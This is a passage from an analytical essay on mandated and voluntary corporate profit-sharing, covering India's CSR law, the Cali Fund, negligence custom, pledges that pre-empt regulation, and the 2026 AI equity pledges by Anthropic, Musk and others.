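CSR spending rose from about ₹10,000 crore in the first year of the rule to nearly ₹35,000 crore (roughly $4 billion) in 2023–24, according to official figures. Because the minimum is a percentage of profit, much of this growth would have happened as profits and prices rose, even if no company had become more generous.

In *The impact of mandated corporate social responsibility*, Dharmapala and Khanna (2018) used the size thresholds that determine which companies the law covers as a natural experiment. They also collected detailed spending figures by hand for some of the largest companies. After the law, large companies that had spent less than 2% of profit increased their spending, while those that had spent more than 2% cut back, an effect they describe as presumably unintended.

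Part of this pattern could be chance. Companies that give an unusually large or small amount one year tend to move back toward their usual level the next, with or without a law. But the law also gave generous companies a reason to cut back to 2%. A company that gave 4% in 2012 stood out from rivals that gave nothing. Once every large company had to give 2%, giving 4% stood out less, and a manager who wanted to save money could point out that Parliament considered 2% enough. The Five Percent Club in Minneapolis gave its members a similar reason to give less when it let companies join at 2%.

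Cuts like these could cancel the whole benefit of a sharing law. Suppose four AI developers earn $5 billion each and have promised a tenth of it, while a fifth earns $80 billion and has promised nothing. The public receives $2 billion. A law then requires everyone to give 2%. If the four keep their promises, the fifth company's $1.6 billion raises the total to $3.6 billion. If they cut back to the legal minimum, the total is $2 billion again, and the law has only shifted most of the cost to the fifth company.

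The more generous Indian companies could cut back because nobody held them to more than 2 percent. A Windfall Clause would hold its signatories to their pledge by contract. But if a tax replaced that obligation, as O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommend, and the tax was lower than the pledge, signatories could cut back too.

### The cost to shareholders

Investors thought the rule would be expensive. In *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017) measured how share prices moved when news about the law came out, and compared companies on either side of the thresholds. They estimate that the law caused an average drop of 4.1% in the share price of companies forced to spend.

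That is about twice what a 2% charge on profits would seem to justify. Some of the difference comes from tax. India generally doesn't let companies deduct CSR spending as a business expense, so 2% of profit before tax comes to nearly 3% of the profit left for shareholders. Investors may also have feared that Parliament would raise the rate, or that managers would spend a lot of time on the projects. The estimate comes mostly from companies near the thresholds, so it may not hold for very large ones.

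Companies that advertised heavily did not lose value, perhaps because CSR helps sell consumer brands. Manchiraju and Rajgopal take the results to mean that companies were already choosing the level of CSR that suited their shareholders, so forcing them to spend more was likely to hurt. *Who Benefits from Mandatory CSR?* also found that the law reduced company value, even after allowing for what companies had given voluntarily. Profitable companies and makers of everyday consumer goods that had already chosen to give did better, while companies with high capital spending did worse. AI developers spend heavily on data centres, so they may be closer to the companies with high capital spending.

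If a 2% duty costs shareholders 4%, that explains why so many companies had not volunteered. But the law makes it harder for investors to favour companies that don't share, because anyone who dislikes section 135 has to look for very small companies or companies abroad. Going abroad might be a serious option for AI developers.

### The Cali Fund

Governments have also tried stating how much companies should contribute without requiring them to pay it. Public databases hold the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes, and companies use them to develop medicines, cosmetics and crops. At a UN biodiversity summit in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, countries agreed to create a fund that would give part of the profits to the places and communities that conserve these species. The Cali Fund opened in February 2025.

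The agreement is a little like section 135. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity decided that a company that uses such data "should contribute" 1% of its profits or 0.1% of its revenue if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At the fund's launch, the United Nations (2025) said that companies were "now expected to contribute". No company is legally obliged to, and an article on the drug-industry site pharmaphorum, *Multilateral benefit sharing mechanism for digital sequence information*, complained that the word "should" did not make this clear.

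The fund had received $10,588 by 10 November 2026, all of it from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). A London School of Economics study had identified 21,690 companies that might contribute, which could together pay $3.65 billion a year at the suggested rates. A more cautious estimate, which assumed that many would not take part, was $929 million a year, about 88,000 times what the fund had received.

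The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* names the first three payers. The British firm Prozomix gave $5,000, E-BIOM of Belgium gave $1,085, and TierraViva AI, a British start-up, gave $1,000. TierraViva AI paid first, nine months after the fund's launch, and its chief executive called the payment an "ice-breaker" for companies that might be hesitating, according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. But TierraViva AI (2025) noted in its letter to the UN that it was too small to fall under the contribution guidelines. The large companies that governments had asked to pay did not contribute.

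A large drug company probably doesn't compare itself with a start-up, so the example may not have influenced any of the companies that mattered. The British government had tried to recruit a more influential first payer. Emails in Carbon Brief's *Revealed Cali Fund for nature still empty as emails show industry hesitation* show that AstraZeneca did not take up an offer to be a "frontrunner" and GSK, the other big British drug company, did not confirm its position.

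The sums were small for such companies. UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against $1bn target* cites a calculation that the 15 largest drug companies could have paid $756 million in total on their 2025 results. That is less than 0.5% of their combined profits of about $161 billion. The share is so low because companies can base their payment on revenue instead of profit, which costs less for any company with a profit margin above 10%. Under the same formula, an AI developer with a 40% profit margin would owe 0.25% of its profit.

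Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told The Straits Times that a company might well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend the money, and worry that a country might not recognise the fund's certificate of payment and charge them again for the same data. The drug industry's international federation says that such questions, rather than a lack of commitment to nature, explain the low participation. Some of these objections are fair. At their next summit, in Armenia in October 2026, governments confirmed the suggested rates but left much of the rest to a meeting in 2028, as Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17* reports. Still, a company that wanted to pay could have done so, as five did.

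India's rule and the Cali Fund differ in who controls the money as well as in legal force. An Indian company picks its own projects and gets the credit for them, whereas contributors to the Cali Fund give up control of their money. India's rule was not very strict at first, since a company that explained its shortfall faced no penalty. But company directors had a legal duty and had to explain any shortfall in a public report. A drug company that pays nothing into the Cali Fund doesn't have to explain anything. Even a weak law requiring each large AI developer to publish what it shared, or why it shared nothing, might therefore put more pressure on outsiders than a percentage that governments merely recommend.

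### When courts turn custom into a duty

A voluntary practice can also affect firms that never adopted it, even without a new statute, because courts in negligence cases treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care.

The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Four years earlier, two tugs pulling coal barges north from Virginia met a storm off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs on the same route had heard the weather forecast and taken shelter. The trial judge found that tugs customarily carried radios, and held the tugs' owner liable partly for not following that custom. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand doubted that this custom existed, since only one company seemed to supply its tugs with radios, but he still held the owner liable. He reasoned that ordinary practice is usually a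 good guide to prudence, but that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" behind what prudence requires, and that courts make the final decision.

A firm can't excuse itself by showing that its rivals were just as careless, and its position is worse if they were more careful. Suppose most AI developers test new models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, one developer does not, and criminals use its model to shut down a hospital. The other developers' tests would help the hospital's case in court, even if the careless developer had never signed a safety pledge. The hospital would also have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and that testing would probably have prevented the attack. Neither would be easy, particularly since the criminals did the immediate damage.

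The same argument fails for profits. Custom helps a court decide how much care is enough when the law already requires care. The law does not generally require companies to share their profits with strangers, so there is no such duty for custom to define. Suppose nine out of ten developers gave away 10 percent of their profits. A translator who had lost her work to AI could not win a suit against the remaining developer, even if she proved that it ignored the custom, because winning customers with a cheaper product is not a legal wrong. Contract law also uses trade custom to fill gaps in agreements, but she has no agreement with the developer.

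A custom of sharing might still have some legal effect. If a company that hadn't signed decided to share, its directors could more easily defend the gift as reasonable under Delaware law when rivals were giving similar amounts, but the custom wouldn't require them to give. It could have a stronger effect if a legislature required AI companies to pay a "reasonable" share of a windfall and let courts set the figure, because courts would naturally look at what signatories gave. Signatories would then have a reason to keep their rates low.

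### Pledges that head off a law

India's voluntary guidelines did not stop Parliament from passing a law four years later. But a voluntary promise can make a law less likely, and O'Keefe and colleagues offered companies this as a reason to sign. *Pre-emption by pledge* means using a voluntary commitment to weaken support for a law that would bind everyone.

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett model companies that first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to campaign for regulation, which takes effort because people have to organise, inform themselves and lobby. Every voluntary cut reduces what the public would gain from a law, so companies cut just enough to make a campaign not worth the effort.

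The harder a sharing law is to pass, the less companies have to pledge to prevent it. Suppose a law would bring the public $10 billion a year, and a campaign certain to pass it would cost the equivalent of $3 billion a year. If companies volunteer slightly more than $7 billion, the law would add less than $3 billion, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody starts one. The companies save almost $3 billion. If the campaign would cost $9 billion, they need to offer only slightly more than $1 billion.

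In this model the public is not worse off, because it can still campaign if the companies offer too little, and otherwise it avoids a political fight. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that factories reduced their toxic emissions faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups, as one would expect if companies were responding to the threat of regulation.

Sharing pledges fit the model's assumptions poorly. The model assumes that the public knows what it is getting and that the companies deliver it. As *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes, the benefits depend on a genuine initiative rather than greenwashing. If a pledge pays out only after a windfall, the public has to give up its campaign now in return for money many years later, when the companies may be much harder to regulate. The $7 billion in the example could also come entirely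 from signatories, in which case a company that never signed would avoid the law without paying anything.

Activists can anticipate this. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company that restrains itself to prevent regulation and activists who start and continue boycotts to make regulation more likely. A group that wanted a tax on AI profits might therefore keep pressuring a developer that had signed a sharing pledge, which would make signing less attractive.

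The best evidence on whether pledges weaken support for laws comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). The paper reports experiments on environmental regulation with American voters, government officials, and environmental activists recruited through the bird conservation group Audubon. Learning that companies had started a fairly modest voluntary programme made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, even the activists, who had presumably thought about such programmes before. Malhotra, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), describes companies' use of such programmes as a signal to citizens, activists and politicians that burdensome regulation is unnecessary.

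The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In an earlier version of the study, Malhotra and colleagues reported that it appeared only when nearly all of them had. So a pledge that two AI developers have signed and four have refused probably does little to reduce support for a tax, because most of the industry has visibly promised nothing. A weak pledge signed by all six is a much greater threat to the tax. Campaigners who spend years persuading the last company to sign, and lower the rate to get its signature, could end up with full membership, very little money and less public support for a law.

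These experiments were about the environment, and they measured what people said when they read about a programme. Support for taxing an AI windfall might be harder to weaken, especially among people who had lost their jobs. People might also change their minds when they learned how small the promised payments were. Signatories who wanted a law could reduce the risk by saying in the pledge that it is no substitute for one, and by naming a tax rate they would support.

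## The AI equity pledges of 2026

In 2026 American politicians and AI developers proposed several ways of giving the public part of the wealth from AI. Nearly all involved equity, meaning shares in the companies, whereas the Windfall Clause would take a portion of yearly profits. Equity suits a developer that is still spending heavily on data centres, because it can hand over shares without using cash. The value of those shares then rises and falls with the company.

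By the end of November, Anthropic, its founders, about half of its staff, Elon Musk and his company SpaceX had all promised shares. Some of these promises are older than they look, and the people who made them had several reasons to act that autumn besides each other's example. The pledges therefore don't by themselves show that the practice was spreading from one developer to the next.

### Proposals that would cover every developer

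In April OpenAI published a paper calling for a "Public Wealth Fund" with a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies. According to Boston 25 News, the fund could invest in several kinds of assets and pay the returns directly to people, including those with no investments of their own. OpenAI gave up nothing by publishing the idea, since a government would have to set up the fund.

In June, President Trump said that AI companies would give back to the public. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would require them to do so through a one-time 50% stock tax. According to a July report, OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed that every leading American developer contribute 5% of its equity. Boston 25 News reported that Altman has talked to lawmakers of both parties about sharing AI companies' equity with the public. None of these ideas had become law by the end of November.

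The Sanders bill and Altman's reported proposal would both cover developers that had promised nothing. Altman may have reason to want this even though OpenAI would pay too. A charge on every leading American developer would largely solve the problem that O'Keefe and colleagues found with investors, because someone choosing between OpenAI and an American rival would lose 5% either way, and only a foreign rival would still have the advantage.

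Altman's shareholders might also prefer giving up 5% to risking a larger loss. A one-in-ten chance of losing half of a company's stock costs as much on average as a certain loss of 5%. If the Sanders bill had more than a one-in-ten chance of passing, and a universal 5% pledge would have stopped it, the proposal would have reduced their expected loss. The bill may never have been that likely to pass, but a 50% chance of a 10% tax has the same average cost. This would be pre-emption by pledge with every firm taking part, the case in which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect.

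OpenAI already had a large shareholder with a public purpose, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. The stake predates all of the year's proposals, so it can't be a response to them. The Foundation has released little of the money so far. Its $1 billion commitment in 2026 to expand its grants was less than 1% of the stake's value at the restructuring.

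### Anthropic, its founders and its staff

On 18 October Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The fund might give to nonprofits or make payments to "specific populations", and Anthropic mentioned AI's effects on workers as one problem the fund could address. The fund may not use the shares for lobbying or political giving. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) puts the stake at about 847 million shares. At $83 each, Anthropic's listing price a month later, they would be worth about $70 billion.

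Anthropic says roughly a fifth of its shares will serve public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy*. The fund accounts for only a quarter of that, and the rest comes from founders and staff, many of whom had pledged well before October.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that all seven Anthropic founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Each owns between 241 and 246 million shares, according to the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four-fifths of their combined holding is about 8% of Anthropic, so the founders have personally promised more than the company has. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) values their promise at $112 billion at the listing price. The founders' pledge has the same weakness as the Giving Pledge, since each founder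 decides when to give.

Anthropic employees can pledge shares to charities they choose. For each share pledged, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if newer, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September. At the listing price, these matching shares would be worth about $46 billion, not counting the employees' own.

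Most of that money will take a while to reach charities. Many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and some will give through donor-advised funds, which hold a donation until the donor recommends a charity. TechCrunch's estimate also assumes that they will all keep their pledges.

### What Anthropic can do with its own fund

Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company that it owns outright. A company that moves its own shares into a wholly owned subsidiary hasn't yet given anything up. Its other shareholders lose only when the subsidiary sells the shares or gives them away.

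Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, said in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the LLC doesn't have to give any money away and that Anthropic could take all of it back. If the fund were a private foundation, it would have to file public tax returns and pay out at least 5% of its assets each year, which would be $3.5 billion on $70 billion. Anthropic has promised to report on what the fund does, but it will decide how much to disclose.

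Anthropic says it chose an LLC so that it can switch between forms of giving. This is a fair reason if the company intends to pay people who lose work to AI. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Boston 25 News that an LLC can make payouts to individuals that a charity could not. The choice also costs Anthropic a tax advantage, since it can claim a deduction only when the shares reach a public charity. Mittendorf thought the announcement was more a statement of future intentions than a present act.

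The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. UA.News gives the baseline as the listing price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share. Bringing the fund to 15% would take five additions. Anthropic's announcement could mean that each addition requires a 50% rise from the price at the previous one, which would put the fifth at about $630 a share, or that each requires a rise of half the listing price, which would put it at about $290.

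These additions are the part of the plan most like the Windfall Clause, because the public's portion would increase with the company's success. But a signatory of the Clause would owe the higher rate, whereas Anthropic's board can decide against every addition. The fund's percentage can also fall. If Anthropic calculated the 5% before it listed, selling new shares to investors would have diluted the fund's stake to about 4.6%.

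Who sits on the board therefore matters a good deal. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but the founders hold 50.1% of that vote through a special share, so they can choose all three. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing, the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Directors who answer to such trustees have less reason than most to protect the share price by keeping the fund small. However, the existing trustees appoint their successors, so the public has no say in choosing them.

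It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the fund. AsiaOne still described the 5% as a plan on 23 November, four days after Anthropic's shares began trading, while UA.News wrote that the fund had received its shares. If the vote came after the listing and followed the ordinary rules, the founders could have approved the fund without any other shareholder's votes.

### Musk's shares for American children

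Within hours of Anthropic's announcement, Musk replied to the company on X, his social media platform, and recommended giving shares "directly to the public". Early on 19 October he promised that in 2027 he would give one of his SpaceX shares to "every kid in America", and called this the first of many. SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Musk says he will gift SpaceX shares to ‘every kid in America’* (2026) valued the gift at $10.5 billion for 72 million children, and noted that Musk has a history of announcing plans that don't happen. He owned about 6.42 billion SpaceX shares in June, so he was offering a little over 1% of them.

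On 25 November SpaceX said it would give one newly issued share to every active Trump Account, and Musk said he would match it. Trump Accounts are tax-advantaged investment accounts for American children, which the White House launched in 2026. Children born between 2025 and 2028 start with $1,000 from the government, and companies and individuals can add money or shares. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Pledges 2 SpaceX Shares To Every Child In America* reports an Axios estimate that the two shares would be worth about $18.35 billion in total, or roughly $255 per child. SpaceX's share price had fallen about 13% since Musk first promised a share.

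The terms are still a little unclear. Musk wrote of every child in the country, while SpaceX's statement covered only active accounts. Gulf News' *SpaceX shares for American kids* reports that the White House said in October that nearly 70 million accounts were open, so the gap may be small if most of them count as active. It also reports that all the shares would be transferred in December. But Broughton's *Elon Musk pledges to give away SpaceX shares to every American child* quotes Musk as saying that his own would follow only in June 2027, when he is free to transfer them.

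The table lists what each party has promised. The values for Anthropic are based on its listing price of $83 a share, and those for SpaceX on its closing price on 25 November.

| Promise | Size | Who decides where it goes | What has to happen first | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion in 2025 | The Foundation | Nothing, as it already holds the shares | Causes the Foundation chooses |
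| Anthropic's fund | 5% of Anthropic, about $70 billion | Anthropic | Stockholder approval | Nonprofits or groups of people, not yet named |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their shares, about $112 billion | Each founder | Each founder has to give | Causes each founder chooses |
| Anthropic's staff match | Over 550 million company shares, about $46 billion, plus the staff's own | Each employee | Employees have to carry out their pledges | Charities |
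| SpaceX | One new share per account, about $9 billion | Fixed in advance | Transfer due in December 2026 | American children with active accounts |
| Musk | One share per child, about $9 billion | Fixed in advance | Transfer due in June 2027 | American children |

Anthropic has promised far more than Musk, but it would also keep more control over what it gives. Once a share is in a child's account, neither Musk nor SpaceX can redirect it to another cause. Anthropic could postpone its fund's first gift for decades. An outsider that wanted to look generous while giving up little could combine Musk's small percentage with Anthropic's control.

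### Whether Anthropic prompted Musk

Musk's first promise is some of the clearest evidence that one developer's sharing promise can prompt another. He posted it within hours of a competitor's announcement, after replying to the competitor directly. It would be a remarkable coincidence if he had already planned to announce it that day.

But the form of Musk's gift didn't come from Anthropic. In July Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, had said she would give a share to each of two million Trump Accounts, so Musk had an example inside his own company of how to give SpaceX shares to children. Michael and Susan Dell had pledged $6.25 billion to the programme, and companies including Visa and Delta Air Lines had also promised support. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's announcement affected the timing of Musk's offer and Shotwell's gift affected its form. He might well have done something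 similar later without Anthropic.

When Musk doubled his pledge in November, Anthropic had made no new promise that he could have been responding to. Five days earlier, though, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that at least one of Anthropic's founders would soon donate to Trump Accounts. If that happens, Anthropic's founders will have moved closer to Musk's method than he has to theirs. They would not necessarily be following him, because the administration runs the programme and praises its donors, so any company that wants the administration's goodwill has a reason to contribute.

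Robert Pavlik, a portfolio manager whose portfolios don't include SpaceX, told The Straits Times that the gift "feels like a publicity stunt". Ray Madoff of Boston College Law School, speaking to Marketplace, calculated that giving the first share through a charitable vehicle could save Musk about $7 billion in tax, so his $10 billion gift would cost him about $3 billion. The shares would be worth just as much to the children, but a donor with a similar tax bill could follow Musk's example for less than it appears to cost.

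### What may have prompted Anthropic

It is harder to show that Anthropic was following OpenAI. Faisal reports that Anthropic describes its fund as roughly analogous to the OpenAI Foundation, so its executives had the comparison in mind. The 5% also matches the figure Altman had reportedly proposed for every leading American developer three months earlier. Anthropic may have taken the number from him and declined the rest of the idea, but 5% is a common figure in philanthropy, as in the Five Percent Club and the payout rule for foundations.

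Anthropic's people were also inclined to give before there was anyone to imitate. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students sharing a car, they talked about which charities do the most good. Many founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to the causes where it will help most. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic who fund many such causes, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. The personal pledges and the staff match account for about 15 of the 20 percentage points that Anthropic counts as devoted to the public. This selection of people already inclined to give would probably have produced most of the total even if no other developer had promised anything.

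Anthropic's stock market listing, rather than its founders' convictions, explains why it announced the company's own 5% pledge in October. It filed its registration documents on 26 October, eight days after announcing the fund (Anthropic, 2026). Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told Boston 25 News that an early announcement helps potential investors "know what they're buying". They can allow for the 5% in the price they pay. A company that announced the same gift a month after listing would have to explain to thousands of new shareholders why their shares were worth less.

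Companies in the industry have also long made public-spirited promises when they list their shares. When Google went public in 2004, its founders wrote that they intended to contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to a charitable foundation. But the listing can't explain Musk's promise, because SpaceX's shares were already trading when he made it.

Both companies had political reasons to make their pledges. Rao (2026), in *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child*, places Musk's offer among technology companies' attempts to win over an increasingly sceptical public. By October, Trump had said that developers would give back, and a senator had proposed taking half of their stock. Developers also had to explain a summer of security breaches by AI systems. Anthropic's announcement came a few months after the summer's proposals, but a company might need about that long to design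 a fund and get its lawyers to approve it, so the delay doesn't count against this explanation.

Google, Meta and Microsoft faced the same politicians and made no comparable promise, which counts against political pressure as a complete explanation. They may have felt less exposed because they made their money in older businesses and can describe themselves as more than AI companies, or they may have thought the Sanders bill would fail. Either way, the shared threat seems to have influenced only the developers that already had another reason to give.

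The founders' inclinations and the listing explain Anthropic's pledge better than OpenAI's example does. OpenAI's planned 2027 listing will help to separate these explanations. If OpenAI announces a new gift of equity shortly before listing, that will resemble Anthropic's case and provide little evidence about peer influence. An equity promise from Google or Meta would be much better evidence, because neither has a listing coming up or has shown any sign of wanting to make such a promise.

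The pledges also differ in form, which is further evidence against a norm. OpenAI had proposed a public fund covering many companies. Anthropic chose a fund that it owns, and Musk chose to give shares to individuals and criticised Anthropic's approach. People following a norm usually agree on roughly what it requires, but these companies seem to agree only that they ought to be seen giving something. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Anthropic's competitor Meta, also uses an LLC, but for his personal philanthropy.

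### Outsiders who own part of a signatory

Boston 25 News' account of the industry's plans in October includes none from Google, Meta or Microsoft. Their silence may suggest that they don't feel expected to make a pledge. American officials felt they had to justify staying out of the land-mine treaty, and companies that felt a similar expectation would probably offer some excuse too. xAI hasn't made a separate promise either, but its parent company's gift covers it in a sense.

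Google will nonetheless pay for part of Anthropic's pledge, because it owns 13.4% of the company. If Anthropic eventually gives away the fund's $70 billion, Google's stake will be worth about $9 billion less, and Amazon's 14.6% stake about $10 billion less. Microsoft and Nvidia, which bought shares at the listing, will lose smaller amounts. Google and Amazon hold shares that carry no vote on general matters, so they probably had little say over the fund, although they knew of it in time to object privately.

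In this way, one developer's promise can affect another developer that never made it, much as the Five Percent Club affected its members' shareholders. But it affects only Google's profits from its investment in Anthropic, and Google keeps everything it earns from its own AI models. If Google won the largest windfall, Anthropic's fund would be worth very little, and Google's share of Anthropic's losses would be no substitute for a pledge of its own.

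### Disagreement over Anthropic's plan

Scholars of philanthropy gave the fund a cautious welcome. Michael Moody of Indiana University said it might be "one of the biggest stories in corporate philanthropy ever". Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, was glad to see the commitment at a time when some billionaires were belittling charity, but he wouldn't get excited until he saw evidence of what the money was doing. He advised Anthropic to support nonprofits that already work well and not to assume that success in technology brings wisdom about giving.

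Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of "playing games" by courting public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. The fund's legal form supports his claim about control. It is early to judge his claim about disclosure, since Anthropic said in October that it would publish more about the fund's structure and governance in the following months.

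Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, raised a more general problem in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good alongside profit, but the company has wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit. Kreps thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. It hasn't been costly so far. Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised nearly $120 billion in and alongside its listing, and investors bought the shares knowing about the fund. But the company also has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If its revenue fell short of them, the board would be tempted to leave the fund's shares where they were, or to take them back.

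Even a willing board would find the fund's suggested purpose difficult to carry out. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express that research on giving people cash is encouraging, but that it may be harder to work out whom AI has affected. When an illustrator loses commissions, the cause may be AI, a recession or another illustrator. Musk avoids this question by giving the same amount to every child, but that sends most of the money to families that AI hasn't harmed. A laid-off translator without children would get nothing, and one with two children would get shares worth about $510.

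### Benefits that stop at the border

Musk's and SpaceX's shares go only to children in the United States, who are about 3% of the world's children. The Sanders tax would presumably raise money for the American government, and a national wealth fund like the one OpenAI proposed would most likely pay Americans. But people worldwide buy AI services and provide the writing and pictures that developers train their models on. Many of the jobs at risk are also in countries with no AI developer of their own to tax, so a call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to an American company's model and receive nothing from any of these plans.

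Their supporters have some reasonable answers. Congress can tax American companies more easily than it can arrange payments to foreigners, and voters are unlikely to support a law that sends most of the money abroad. Trump Accounts already exist for nearly every American child, but nothing similar exists worldwide. A worldwide payment would also be very small. Split equally, Anthropic's $70 billion would come to less than $9 for each person on Earth, or about $200 for each American. A fund meant to help people abroad would do better to concentrate on the poorest, for whom $200 is worth far more than it is to most Americans.

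Anthropic's promises are the most likely to benefit people outside the United States. Nothing in its announcement restricts the fund to the country, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said in May that she wanted "everyone around the world" to share in the prosperity from AI. Staff who follow effective altruism may also give heavily to global health. Still, one of the first large gifts around the time of the listing, which didn't come from the fund, was $50 million to the city of San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

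Political pressure could push the fund in the same direction. If a developer shares its wealth mainly to avoid a tax, it will want to please the people who could impose one, and they answer to American voters. A gift to a clinic in Malawi may do far more good than a share in a child's account in Ohio, but it gives an Ohio senator no reason to vote against the tax.

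## Why a sharing norm could fail to reach the leading developer

The developers that promised equity in 2026 couldn't be sure which of them, if any, would earn a windfall. A developer that was fairly sure it would earn one would face a much harder choice. If it refused to share, the public would get very little, even if every other company agreed to share.

### The cost to a likely winner

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated what signing the Windfall Clause would have cost a firm in 2019. Their hypothetical firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488.12 billion every year forever. Shareholders care less about payments that are decades away, so the estimate discounts payments by 10% a year. The first payment comes after 41 years, which reduces its value to about $6.5 billion. Each later payment is worth 10% less than the one before, so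 all the payments together are worth ten times the first, or $64.9 billion. The firm has a 1% chance of owing this, so the expected cost of signing is $649 million.

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that $649 million is only about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. The comparison undersells their proposal, because Gilead gave its money in a single year, while the $649 million is the cost of the whole commitment, equivalent on the same arithmetic to about $65 million a year. Dividing by 1.1 for each year, the usual way to apply a 10% discount rate, would raise the estimate to about $1.1 billion, which a large company could still afford.

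A firm likely to earn a windfall couldn't dismiss the cost so easily. The second and third rows of the table change only the chance of a windfall and the date of the first payment.

| Chance of a windfall | Years until the first payment | Present value of the payments if the windfall comes | Expected cost of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | $64.9 billion | $649 million |
| 50% | 41 | $64.9 billion | $32.5 billion |
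| 50% | 5 | $2.88 trillion | $1.44 trillion |

The cost rises about 2,200-fold from the first row to the last, because the better odds multiply it by 50 and the shorter wait multiplies it by about 44.

Suppose signing brings a developer goodwill worth $1 billion. The long shot in the first row would sign even if nobody else had, because the goodwill is worth more than what it would give up. The favourite in the last row would give up $1.44 trillion for the same $1 billion. If five rivals had already signed, the favourite would join them only if each signature had raised its cost of staying out by nearly $290 billion. So the firm closest to winning has the highest threshold, and probably behaves like developer F in the six-firm example, which would not sign however many others did.

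O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a firm will probably become less willing to sign as its prospects improve, which is why they call the project time-sensitive. They even treat a signature as evidence that the signer doesn't expect a windfall soon. A company that signs while its prospects are poor will still owe the money if it later becomes the favourite, but this doesn't help if the favourite never signed.

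Some benefits of signing grow with the windfall. The payments take just under 10% of the favourite's expected profits. If signing made the favourite 20 percentage points less likely to lose half of those profits to taxes or expropriation, it would save about as much as it cost. O'Keefe and colleagues think a public backlash could make that threat serious. But they also expect a company with a windfall to have the resources to fight a new tax, and they say it is hard to predict which side would win. A favourite that expected to defeat the tax wouldn't sign for protection against it.

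Another suggestion is that firms with better prospects might accept smaller obligations, but the discount needed is too large to be practical. To bring the leading developer's expected cost down to $649 million, the distributor would have to accept about $220 million a year instead of $488 billion.

### Pledges that stay dormant

The Clause doesn't restrict how a signatory spends its money until that signatory's profits pass 0.1% of gross world product. Before then, rivals have no conduct to copy, and critics of a developer that hasn't signed can't point to payments that signatories have made.

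The small early payments that O'Keefe and colleagues recommend would be visible to rivals, but even those would start late. In the 2060 example, a firm owes nothing until its annual profits reach $268 billion, and at $300 billion it would owe $320 million, or about 0.1%. A developer that is losing money would pay nothing. SpaceX's AI arm lost $1.2 billion in 2025, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*. A small charge on revenue would begin sooner, but it would take cash from developers just when they want it for data centres.

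A developer could deal with the problem more fully by giving away shares now. An independent charity that owned 5% of the developer could publish what it received and spent, and rivals would have an exact figure to match or explain away. If a 5% stake amounts to 5% of pre-tax profits, the public would get more from it than from the Clause unless the developer became so successful that its profits exceeded about 1.3% of world product.

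A developer could combine the two by giving a charity bonds that convert into shares only if profits reach windfall levels, a variant O'Keefe and colleagues list. The charity would exist from the start and could keep reminding people of the promise, but it would have no income to show them.

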